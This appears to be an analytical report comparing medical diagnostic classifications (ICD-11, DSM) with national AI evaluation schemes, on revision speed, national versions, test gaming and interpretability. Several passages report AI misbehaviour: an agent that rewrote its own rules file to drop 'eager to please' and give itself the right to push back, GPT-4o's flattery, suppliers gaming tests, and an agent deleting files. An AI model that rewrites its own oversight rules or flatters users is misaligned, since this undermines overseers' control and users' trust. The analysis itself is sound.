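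WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 132 countries as "at various stages of implementation" in May 2026. Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing data, gives the same total for May 2024 and breaks it down. By then 72 countries had started work, which could mean translation, 50 were running or expanding pilots, and 14 had begun to collect or report data. (These add up to 136, so some countries must appear twice.) Only about one in ten of the 132 was therefore using ICD-11 for its main purpose in May 2024. The total was the same two years later, though countries may have advanced from one stage to the next.

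WHO also reports that its online service handled 70,000 death certificates in three months, less than 0.5% of the roughly 15 million deaths in that time. The true share is higher because countries can also use WHO's offline software.

The United States has barely started adopting the ICD-11 for billing. NCVHS wrote to the health secretary about the ICD-11 in 2019 and 2021, and in 2023 it called for immediate action to avoid another late and expensive switch. It later asked the health department to put one office in charge. Becerra (2024), then the health secretary, replied that the department would consider this "at the appropriate time". RACmonitor's *ICD-11 in 2025* (2025) described the country as still in an exploratory phase.

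Officials are still adding to the old list. The agenda for CDC's September *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee Virtual Meeting* (2026) includes proposals on the side effects of kratom, a herbal drug, and on drowning after an electric shock. According to Avalere Health's *ICD-10 C&M Committee 2026 Spring Meeting* (2026), some changes from the March meeting may take effect as late as October 2027, so a switch before then looks very unlikely.

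The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). NCVHS had described coding deaths with the ICD as a condition of membership, so that obligation has presumably ended. American officials can still use the ICD-11 free of charge, but they no longer have a vote in the assembly that governs it.

Australia has delayed too. In 2022 it set up a task force to work out what it needed to know before deciding whether to adopt the ICD-11. AIHW's *Health Classifications Update #8* (2025) reports that the task force had extended its timetable to June 2026. Each country pays the whole cost of its own switch, while much of the benefit, comparable data, goes to everyone else. Waiting can therefore make sense for each country even if all of them would gain from moving together. Organisations that answered NCVHS's call for comments also reasonably wanted better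 evidence that the benefits would justify the cost.

### National versions of the ICD

Many countries use modified versions of WHO's list. The ICD-10 has about 14,000 codes, and the American clinical modification, the ICD-10-CM, has more than 70,000. Australia, Canada and Germany also have their own versions. Countries mostly add detail for payment and record-keeping, such as which arm a patient broke and whether the visit is the first for that injury. A national version also lets a government put off a contested category, as South Korea has done with gaming disorder.

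Extra detail does little harm if analysts can add the narrow codes back together. Changing a code's meaning does more harm. In WHO's ICD-10, F23 covers acute and transient psychotic disorders, some of which can last up to three months. In the American version, F23 is brief psychotic disorder, which the DSM defines as lasting less than a month. Comparing F23 counts from Denmark and Ohio would therefore mean comparing different conditions.

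The ICD-11 may reduce the need for national versions. WHO or a country can draw a shorter list for a particular use from its large common database of conditions, and doctors can attach extra codes for details such as severity or the side of the body. NCVHS thinks the United States could avoid a full modification this way and save years of work. But early studies found that the ICD-11, with nine added codes, could fully represent slightly under 60% of the most frequently used American codes. WHO's free licence also doesn't permit altered versions, so a new American modification would need WHO's agreement.

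WHO publishes tables that match ICD-10 codes to ICD-11 codes, but it warns that they are for comparing data, not for automatically converting old records.

### The APA's plan for the next DSM

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) proposed to stop revising the DSM in large, infrequent steps. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) summarises five papers by a committee led by the psychiatrist Maria Oquendo. One sets out the overall strategy, and the other four deal with the manual's structure, biological markers, patients' functioning and quality of life, and their social circumstances.

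The committee suggested a new name, the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual, because for about 50 years the manual's goal has no longer been just to supply hospital and census statistics, according to the reason quoted in Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026). The suggestion seems to have become a decision by May, when Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) stated that the next DSM "will be renamed".

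Under the proposed structure, a diagnosis would be one of four parts of an assessment. Psychiatry at the Margins describes the committee's own example, a patient whose record would look like this:

| Part of the assessment | Entry for the example patient |
|---|---|
| Context, including other illnesses and daily functioning | Low income, possible job loss, physical abuse in childhood, irritable bowel syndrome |
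| Biological factors | An overactive amygdala on a brain scan |
| Diagnoses, which can be broad or specific | Prolonged grief disorder, PTSD with dissociative symptoms, alcohol use disorder |
| Features that cut across diagnoses | Anxiety |

The second part would be empty for most patients today. The committee concedes that no biological marker, apart from recent tests for Alzheimer's, is accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. Critics such as Ghaemi and Ruffalo object that the diagnoses in the third part still lack validity.

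The largest change for courts and insurers would be the timing of revisions. WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reports that the APA has revised the DSM every 15 years or so, and now wants "a living document" that it can update online. It has set no date for the first version. According to PsychiatryOnline, the APA took what it saw as a first step in 2017, before the roadmap, under a committee that would review new data as they came in. Prolonged grief disorder entered the manual through that process.

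### Small changes and large ones

Frequent revision would let the APA correct mistakes sooner. Asperger's disorder stayed in the manual for 19 years, although clinics could not apply it consistently. Smaller changes should also affect fewer patients and disrupt fewer statistics at a time.

People need to know which criteria applied on a given day. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a patient in March, the APA tightens the criteria in June, and the insurer reviews the claim in September. The insurer's decision could depend on which version it applies. In *Hall*, Justice Alito worried about similar instability.

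Under the 2024 US insurance rules, whose enforcement the government has suspended, a new version of the DSM counts as current only from the first plan year that starts at least a year after publication. This works well for a manual that gets a new edition every 15 years. If the APA changed one criterion a month, it would be unclear what counted as a new version.

The American billing codes have a better revision process. CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee* describes a process in which outsiders submit proposals, the committee discusses them at public meetings, and the health department makes the final decisions. Changes take effect only on 1 April or 1 October. The APA could likewise accept proposals all year but publish numbered versions on fixed dates and keep the old ones online. Courts and insurers would still have a manual almost as stable as the current one.

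Dated versions would not prevent slow drift. If 20 yearly updates each made a diagnosis 2% more common, it would end up 49% more common (1.02²⁰ = 1.49), and no single update would attract much attention. To detect this drift, the APA would need to test new criteria against a fixed older version as well as last year's.

### Official AI lists and the pace of new models

AI schemes have so far changed much faster. China's standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 29 February 2024. Digital Policy Alert records a consultation on the draft national standard from May to July that year. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, 20 months after the first document. In that time DeepSeek, one of the companies that helped draft the standard, released V2, V3, R1 and V3.1.

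The Chinese drafters handle the difference in pace by letting some parts of the scheme change faster than others. Providers must update their test questions at least monthly and their list of banned keywords at least weekly, while the 31 risks stay fixed. The State Administration for Market Regulation also requires providers to reassess a model after "important" updates, but does not define "important" in the main text, so providers have some discretion to treat an update as minor.

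Even so, the numbers understate how much the committee revised. In 2024 it told providers to watch for long-term risks, such as AI that can deceive humans or copy itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or create biological weapons. The main text of the 2025 standard omits this instruction. The list of 31 risks, which providers have to build their tests around, stayed almost word for word the same, as we would expect from the medical comparison.

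Vought's memo will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the director of the White House budget office decides otherwise. The DSM and the ICD have no expiry date, so someone has to make the case for changing them. The memo's expiry date is a real but weak safeguard against keeping rules out of habit, since the director can renew the memo without showing that it worked. Letting it lapse would not end its effects, because the executive order has no expiry date and terms that agencies have already put into contracts would stay there until the contracts ended or the parties changed them.

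Two years is a short time between revisions of a classification, but the models it covers may be replaced sooner. Anthropic's two studies of Claude's values, from February 2025 and May 2026, had no model in common. An official who wants to know whether models became more neutral between 2025 and 2028 can't just compare the two years' scores, because both the models and the test will probably have changed. The official would need to run the new test on the old models, or at least on their stored answers, as the statisticians did with the death certificates of 1996, so someone has to keep the models or the answers.

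### A question about Taiwan

Medical lists differ between countries mainly in detail, but official lists of AI values can call for opposite answers when a user asks a chatbot, "Is Taiwan an independent country?"

Taiwan has its own elected government, army and passports. The People's Republic of China claims the island but has never governed it. Most countries, including the United States, have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Whether these facts make Taiwan a country depends partly on what the word means and partly on politics.

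Vought's memo asks for truthfulness and neutrality, while the relevant Chinese risks are inciting separatism, undermining national unity and harming the national image. Nobody has published official verdicts on this question, so those below are inferences from the two texts:

| The chatbot's answer | Under the American memo | Under the Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is part of China | Probably fails, because it presents one side's claim as settled fact | Passes |
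| Taiwan is an independent country | Doubtful, because it ignores the dispute | Fails |
| Taiwan governs itself, China claims it, and governments disagree about its status | Passes | Probably fails |
| A refusal | Unclear; it says nothing false but gives no information | Passes the output test |

Only the refusal has a fair chance under both. But Chinese providers can't refuse everything about the subject, because the questions their models should answer must include at least 20 on each of several topics, including China's history, geography and political system.

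The Chinese pass marks alone would not force a developer to change the third answer. Only 50 of the 2,000 questions in the smallest permitted bank need to be about separatism and national unity, so a model that failed only those 50 would score 97.5% and pass easily. The binding rules of 2023 put more pressure on developers because they forbid such content however rarely it appears.

### Whether developers will ship national versions

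A developer that serves both markets could train two models or give one model different instructions and filters in each country. The history of the ICD suggests that developers will do one or the other, and that official scores from different countries will become harder to compare. This prediction is an inference, but the reasons for national versions look stronger in AI than in medicine, because governments want different content as well as detail.

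Vought's memo gives companies another reason to make a separate American version. An agency that wants more information about a model may ask the vendor about changes made to comply with rules from any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". That covers American states such as California as well as foreign countries. The agency may also ask which training took place abroad. The memo doesn't forbid any such change, and an agency has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a chatbot follows another government's line on Taiwan. But a company with one global model would have to list every such change, while a company with a separate American version could truthfully say it had made none.

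National versions already exist. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a copy of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. The same month, Alibaba's chairman said that Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for iPhones in China. Elsewhere, Apple was using its own models and OpenAI's.

Some evidence also counts against this prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so they can ignore the Chinese list. The American and European lists conflict much less directly, since both require truthful answers, and one model could probably satisfy both. Separate versions are also expensive to test and maintain. The prediction is therefore much stronger for companies that sell both in China and abroad than for those that sell only in America and Europe.

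National AI schemes could be harder to compare than national disease classifications. National versions of the ICD-10 share most of their broad headings, so researchers can still compare countries under those headings. The Chinese, American and European AI schemes have no common set of questions. A small common set would help, much as the ICD-11's database does. Government AI safety institutes from several countries have run joint tests since late 2024, but China does not belong to their network.

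A researcher could test the prediction at the end of 2028 by choosing ten companies whose models are officially available in at least two of China, the United States and the European Union. The researcher would ask each company's service the same 200 political questions several times from each place, in the same language. The first half of the prediction is wrong if, for most of the companies, answers vary no more between places than between repeats in one place. The second half is wrong if at least two of the three authorities have by then published scores for the same version of a model on the same questions.

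## Where AI systems differ from patients

A researcher can put the same 200 political questions to a chatbot several times in an afternoon, and the chatbot will have no memory of its earlier answers. A patient would remember the earlier rounds, so a psychiatrist who repeated questions this way would mostly learn how the patient reacts to repetition.

Jeong defends the medical comparison by arguing that doctors and AI engineers both look after a complex system without directly seeing what happens inside it. But engineers have tools that doctors lack, and officials who classify AI have difficulties that doctors mostly don't, so some of the predictions from medicine should be weaker for AI and others stronger.

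### Testing one case thousands of times

*Do LLMs Have Values?* tested 106 models with 150,000 queries each. The queries described situations with four kinds of pressure (economic hardship, social norms, danger to the community and rank), each at five strengths, for 625 combinations. Pressure from social norms significantly changed eight of the ten values measured, and pressure from rank changed six. Power, pleasure and excitement changed easily, while concern for others barely changed. When the models reasoned before answering, most kinds of pressure had 10% to 14% less effect, but danger had 13% more.

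Psychiatrists can't assign people to every combination of poverty and danger, so they have to compare people whose lives differ in many ways at once. They also can't wait for very rare behaviour, but someone testing an AI model can. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000, a run of 30,000 test conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't always produce the same answer, though. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 each of 55 questions from the World Values Survey five times. Of the 47 questions with more than one usable answer, 40 got the same answer every time. Removing the survey instructions made Claude refuse more often but didn't change the values in the answers it gave. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, by contrast, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 guessed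 which emoji went with a tweet and gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the queries over five runs. A tester therefore has to measure consistency separately for each kind of question.

Tests of AI systems are easy to repeat, which should reduce the problems of rater agreement and validity more than any others. Testers can regrade stored answers to find out whether a disagreement comes from the graders or the model. Repeating tests doesn't help them decide where the pass mark should be or who should set it, and it makes gaming worse because suppliers can repeat the tests too.

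### Biomarkers and the inside of a model

Psychiatrists have long wanted biomarkers, measurable signs in the blood, genes or brain that would support a diagnosis independently of the symptoms. *Candidate biomarkers in psychiatric disorders* (2023) concludes that 50 years of heavy investment produced many candidates, but that the overwhelming majority have not proved good enough for clinical use. One reason is that many studies are small. In *Neuroimaging and neurophysiologic biomarkers for diagnosis and prognosis of depressive disorders*, Sowerby, Landsteiner and colleagues (2026) found 441 studies that used brain scans or electrical recordings to diagnose common mental disorders or predict their course, 263 of which had fewer than 100 participants.

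Promising early results also tend to fade. For example, treatment trials did not consistently confirm cortisol, a stress hormone, or C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, as markers for depression (Khalsa, Barch and colleagues, 2026, *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry*). The paper's main success story is Alzheimer's disease. Under the American labels for two new Alzheimer's drugs, doctors should confirm that a patient has deposits of the protein amyloid before starting treatment. Alzheimer's researchers had the advantage of being able to check for these deposits after death, whereas nobody knows what to look for in the brain of a person who had generalised anxiety disorder.

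AI researchers can read every number inside a model if they have its weights. To find a value, they typically collect answers that express it and answers that don't, record the model's internal activity for each, and subtract one average from the other:

value direction = average activity when the value is expressed − average activity when it isn't

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) did this for ten values in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, using answers to 26,334 real queries. They then added each direction to a model's activity while it answered new questions. This raised the model's questionnaire score for the matching value by an average of 1.7 points on a six-point scale, across five languages. In a separate test of behaviour, adding the direction for power made a model seek power more, and adding the direction for benevolence made it seek power less. Psychiatric biomarkers seldom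 come with evidence this direct. A doctor who finds inflammation in a depressed patient, for example, doesn't know whether it caused the depression.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) mapped 385 personality scales, such as warm to cold, inside one small model and compared the map with volunteers' 77 million ratings of fictional characters. Traits that went together in people's ratings also tended to go together in the model, with a correlation of 0.77, or 0.71 with near-synonyms removed.

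This match is impressive, but it reflects the model's knowledge of traits, not its own character. A novelist can likewise understand cruelty without being cruel. When the team used the map to infer the personalities of 256 other characters from their quoted lines, the results agreed only moderately with people's ratings (a median correlation of 0.33). The results were least accurate for characters who talk differently from how they act. For example, Little John's blunt lines were scored as cold, though people rate him as a warm companion. The same method might misjudge a chatbot that speaks politely but does harm.

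Researchers may also succeed at reading a trait from a model's activity largely because of the vocabulary in the text. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reproduced several well-known results using word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers based on which words tend to appear together. There is no model behind these vectors that could feel or believe anything. They still separated sentences about pain from similar sentences, scoring 0.85 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and did about as well at identifying emotions in stories that never named the emotion. Barenholtz did not test values, and the criticism does not apply to experiments like Han and colleagues', which changed what the model did.

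Han and colleagues' method has a different weakness, because it relied on another AI model to decide which answers expressed each value. If that model combined two different things under "benevolence", the direction will combine them too. *Transdiagnostic Biomarkers of Psychopathology* similarly attributes part of psychiatry's failure to researchers looking for the biology of diagnoses that mix different kinds of patients and overlap with one another. The AI studies also examined even fewer cases. Geng and colleagues examined one model, and Han and colleagues mainly used three, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

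Measuring a model's internals could eventually reduce the validity problem, and perhaps gaming too, if suppliers find it easier to improve a model's answers than the internal processes that produce them. But officials would need access to the weights, which Vought's memo discourages agencies from demanding. Psychiatry's experience suggests that officials will still be judging models by their outputs at the end of 2028. This inference will be wrong if Chinese, American or European authorities have by then passed or failed any model because of an internal measurement.

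### Whether a bad value is a malfunction

Unlike patients, some AI systems have a published document describing what they are supposed to value. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has its Model Spec. A tester can therefore ask whether a model behaves as its maker said it should, which is a fairly factual question. When Zhang and colleagues asked AI judges this about OpenAI's models, the judges often disagreed, even though they had a text to refer to.

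The best-known attempt to separate fact from value in psychiatry is Jerome Wakefield's account of disorder as harmful dysfunction. A condition is a disorder only if it does harm, which is a value judgement, and if some mechanism in the person fails to do what evolution shaped it to do, which is a matter of fact. Being unable to read is harmful, but it is a disorder only if something has gone wrong in the brain, not if the person never went to school. Wakefield (2023) argues in *The promise of evolutionary psychiatry* that this test separates disorders from ordinary problems in living and answers critics who call psychiatry a form of social control. By this standard, General Grigorenko had no disorder, because no mechanism in him had failed, even though he caused trouble for the Soviet state.

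The usual objection is that nobody can say with much confidence what evolution shaped a mental mechanism to do. The DSM doesn't specify these functions, and it requires a "dysfunction" without defining the term. According to Psychiatric Times, its criteria rely on everyday ideas of what is normal.

An AI model's designers are alive and have written down what they wanted. But the model also has something like an evolutionary history in what its training rewarded, and the two can conflict. In its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to flatter users. But before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, it added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour flattering answers. The model's flattery was a malfunction by the Model Spec's standard, but it was also roughly what training had shaped the model to do.

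Officials would do better to use the document. Almost any fault could be excused as something the training rewarded, whereas a company has chosen its published words and can be held to them. With the document as the standard, Wakefield's two questions give different answers for different behaviours:

| Behaviour | Does it depart from the maker's intentions? | Is it harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o praises a terrible business plan | Yes | Most people would say so |
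| A chatbot uses a greeting its maker told it to avoid | Yes | No |
| A chatbot writes letters for a fraudster because its maker set no limits | No | Yes |
| A chatbot refuses to discuss Taiwan because its maker trained it to refuse | No | Governments disagree |

Only the flattery is a harmful dysfunction. Calling a value "bad" is partly a factual claim when the maker intended a different value. When the maker intended the value and a government objects to it, the dispute is only about harm, and calling the value a defect presents a political disagreement as a technical finding.

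Such disputes will be common because even carefully written values reflect some cultures more than others. Pourdavood found that Claude's survey answers were most like those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, with the United States 14th. On most questions, Claude's answer was outside the range of all the national averages. That is less extreme than it sounds, because a person who picks the end of a scale is also outside that range, and the study chose questions on which countries disagree. But telling Claude that the user was writing from a country such as Egypt or Japan changed the tone of its advice and not the substance. An Egyptian official could reasonably object to this, and Anthropic could reasonably reply that Claude was working as intended.

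Almost everyone agrees that pneumonia is bad, but people openly disagree about which values an AI should have. The ICD as a whole is therefore a poor guide to disputes over AI values, and the closest precedents are its contested entries, such as homosexuality and gaming disorder. Open disagreement about values should strengthen two of the mechanisms seen in medicine, the struggle for control of the list and the growth of national versions.

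Published specifications should make it harder to mistake a label for an explanation, because anyone can compare the label with what the maker wanted. They also give companies a new way to game a scheme, because a company judged by its own document has a reason to promise less. Upcoding suggests that if a regulator starts to penalise departures from published specifications, companies will probably make theirs vaguer. To check this, two people working separately could count the specific, testable commitments in each company's document before the first penalty and two years after it. If the number hasn't fallen, the prediction is wrong.

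### Changing instructions and short lives

Jeong describes an AI agent that could edit the text file setting out its rules and personality. The file changed 14 times in 30 days, and the agent made 12 of those changes. It deleted the phrase "eager to please" and gave itself the right to push back against instructions. Its weights never changed, so an official who tested the underlying model before and after would have found no difference.

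A model can also change within one conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that the default helpful persona corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and that some ordinary conversations gradually move the model away from it. Han and colleagues found that values from instructions and values learned in training work partly through different internal features. When they removed what the two shared, the directions from instructions kept about three-quarters of their effect on a questionnaire, while those from training kept about a quarter. A check for trained values could therefore miss some that a customer's instructions add.

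A psychiatric diagnosis applies to one person, even if that person behaves differently at work and at home. An AI label could refer to the weights alone, the weights with a company's instructions, or a finished product with tools and memory. This makes the validity problem worse, because a score for one of these may not apply to the others. Suppliers could also easily game a test by submitting the model with unusually cautious instructions. Agreement between graders shouldn't suffer, because they would still read the same transcripts.

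Robins and Guze could follow patients for years to see whether a diagnosis predicted anything, but a company may retire a model before anyone finishes such a study. *Do LLMs Have Values?* found different value profiles in successive releases from the same family, so results from one release can't be assumed to hold for the next. AI categories should be easier to remove than medical ones, because no model will lose therapy or a place at a special school, and resistance should therefore be weaker than it was to the end of Asperger's disorder. Suppliers and testing firms that have built their procedures around a category may still defend it.

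### A few makers with many users

Patients come from millions of families, but a handful of companies make the models that most people use. Studies that count models can therefore seem to have more evidence than they do. *Do LLMs Have Values?* sorted survey respondents into five types and matched each model to the nearest type. Nine of 12 leading commercial models were closest to the Dynamic Challenger, a type that covers only about one person in ten. Six of those nine came from OpenAI, and the other three came from three different companies. The pattern still needs explaining because it appears across four developers, but it is weaker evidence of a general fact about AI than the same result from nine developers would be.

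Because so few companies build the AI systems being classified, a category may describe one company's habits. These companies also hold much of the evidence, which gives them more power to shape the taxonomy in their own interest. But having so few companies makes mistakes easier to correct, because a company can withdraw a faulty model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, while doctors have no such option with a disease.

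### Aviation's separate channel for mistakes

Aviation, like medicine, has long experience of official categories. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

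The American response included the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but does not run it, because pilots did not trust the body that could take away their licences. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

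Aviation also has a shared international list of categories, such as loss of control in flight, bird strikes and leaving the runway. The categories describe what happened, not whose fault it was, and one event can fall under several. A hospital may earn more by choosing a different diagnosis code, but an investigator gains nothing by recording a bird strike as something else. The aviation comparison therefore predicts less gaming and fewer fights over definitions than the medical one.

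It is harder to show that this arrangement saves lives. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, warning systems and training have improved too. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people stayed silent.

The comparison with aviation safety reporting works best for AI faults that everyone recognises, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. It works badly for neutrality, because people disagree about what a good answer on immigration looks like. Anonymity would also be harder than it is for NASA, which can conceal one pilot among hundreds of thousands, because a detailed report about a popular chatbot would often identify its maker.

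Separate reporting can't replace pass marks either, because an agency still has to decide what to buy. Aviation has both. The FAA certifies aircraft and punishes deliberate violations, while NASA collects the reports. Under the European code, the European Commission has so far held both roles. Signatories must report serious incidents to its AI Office, and it can also fine them.

If aviation is the better guide, developers will report more near misses to a body that can't punish them than to one that can. A government could test this by opening a channel run by such a body alongside its compulsory one and counting the near misses that the same companies report to each over two years. The prediction is wrong if the new channel receives no more reports than the compulsory one.
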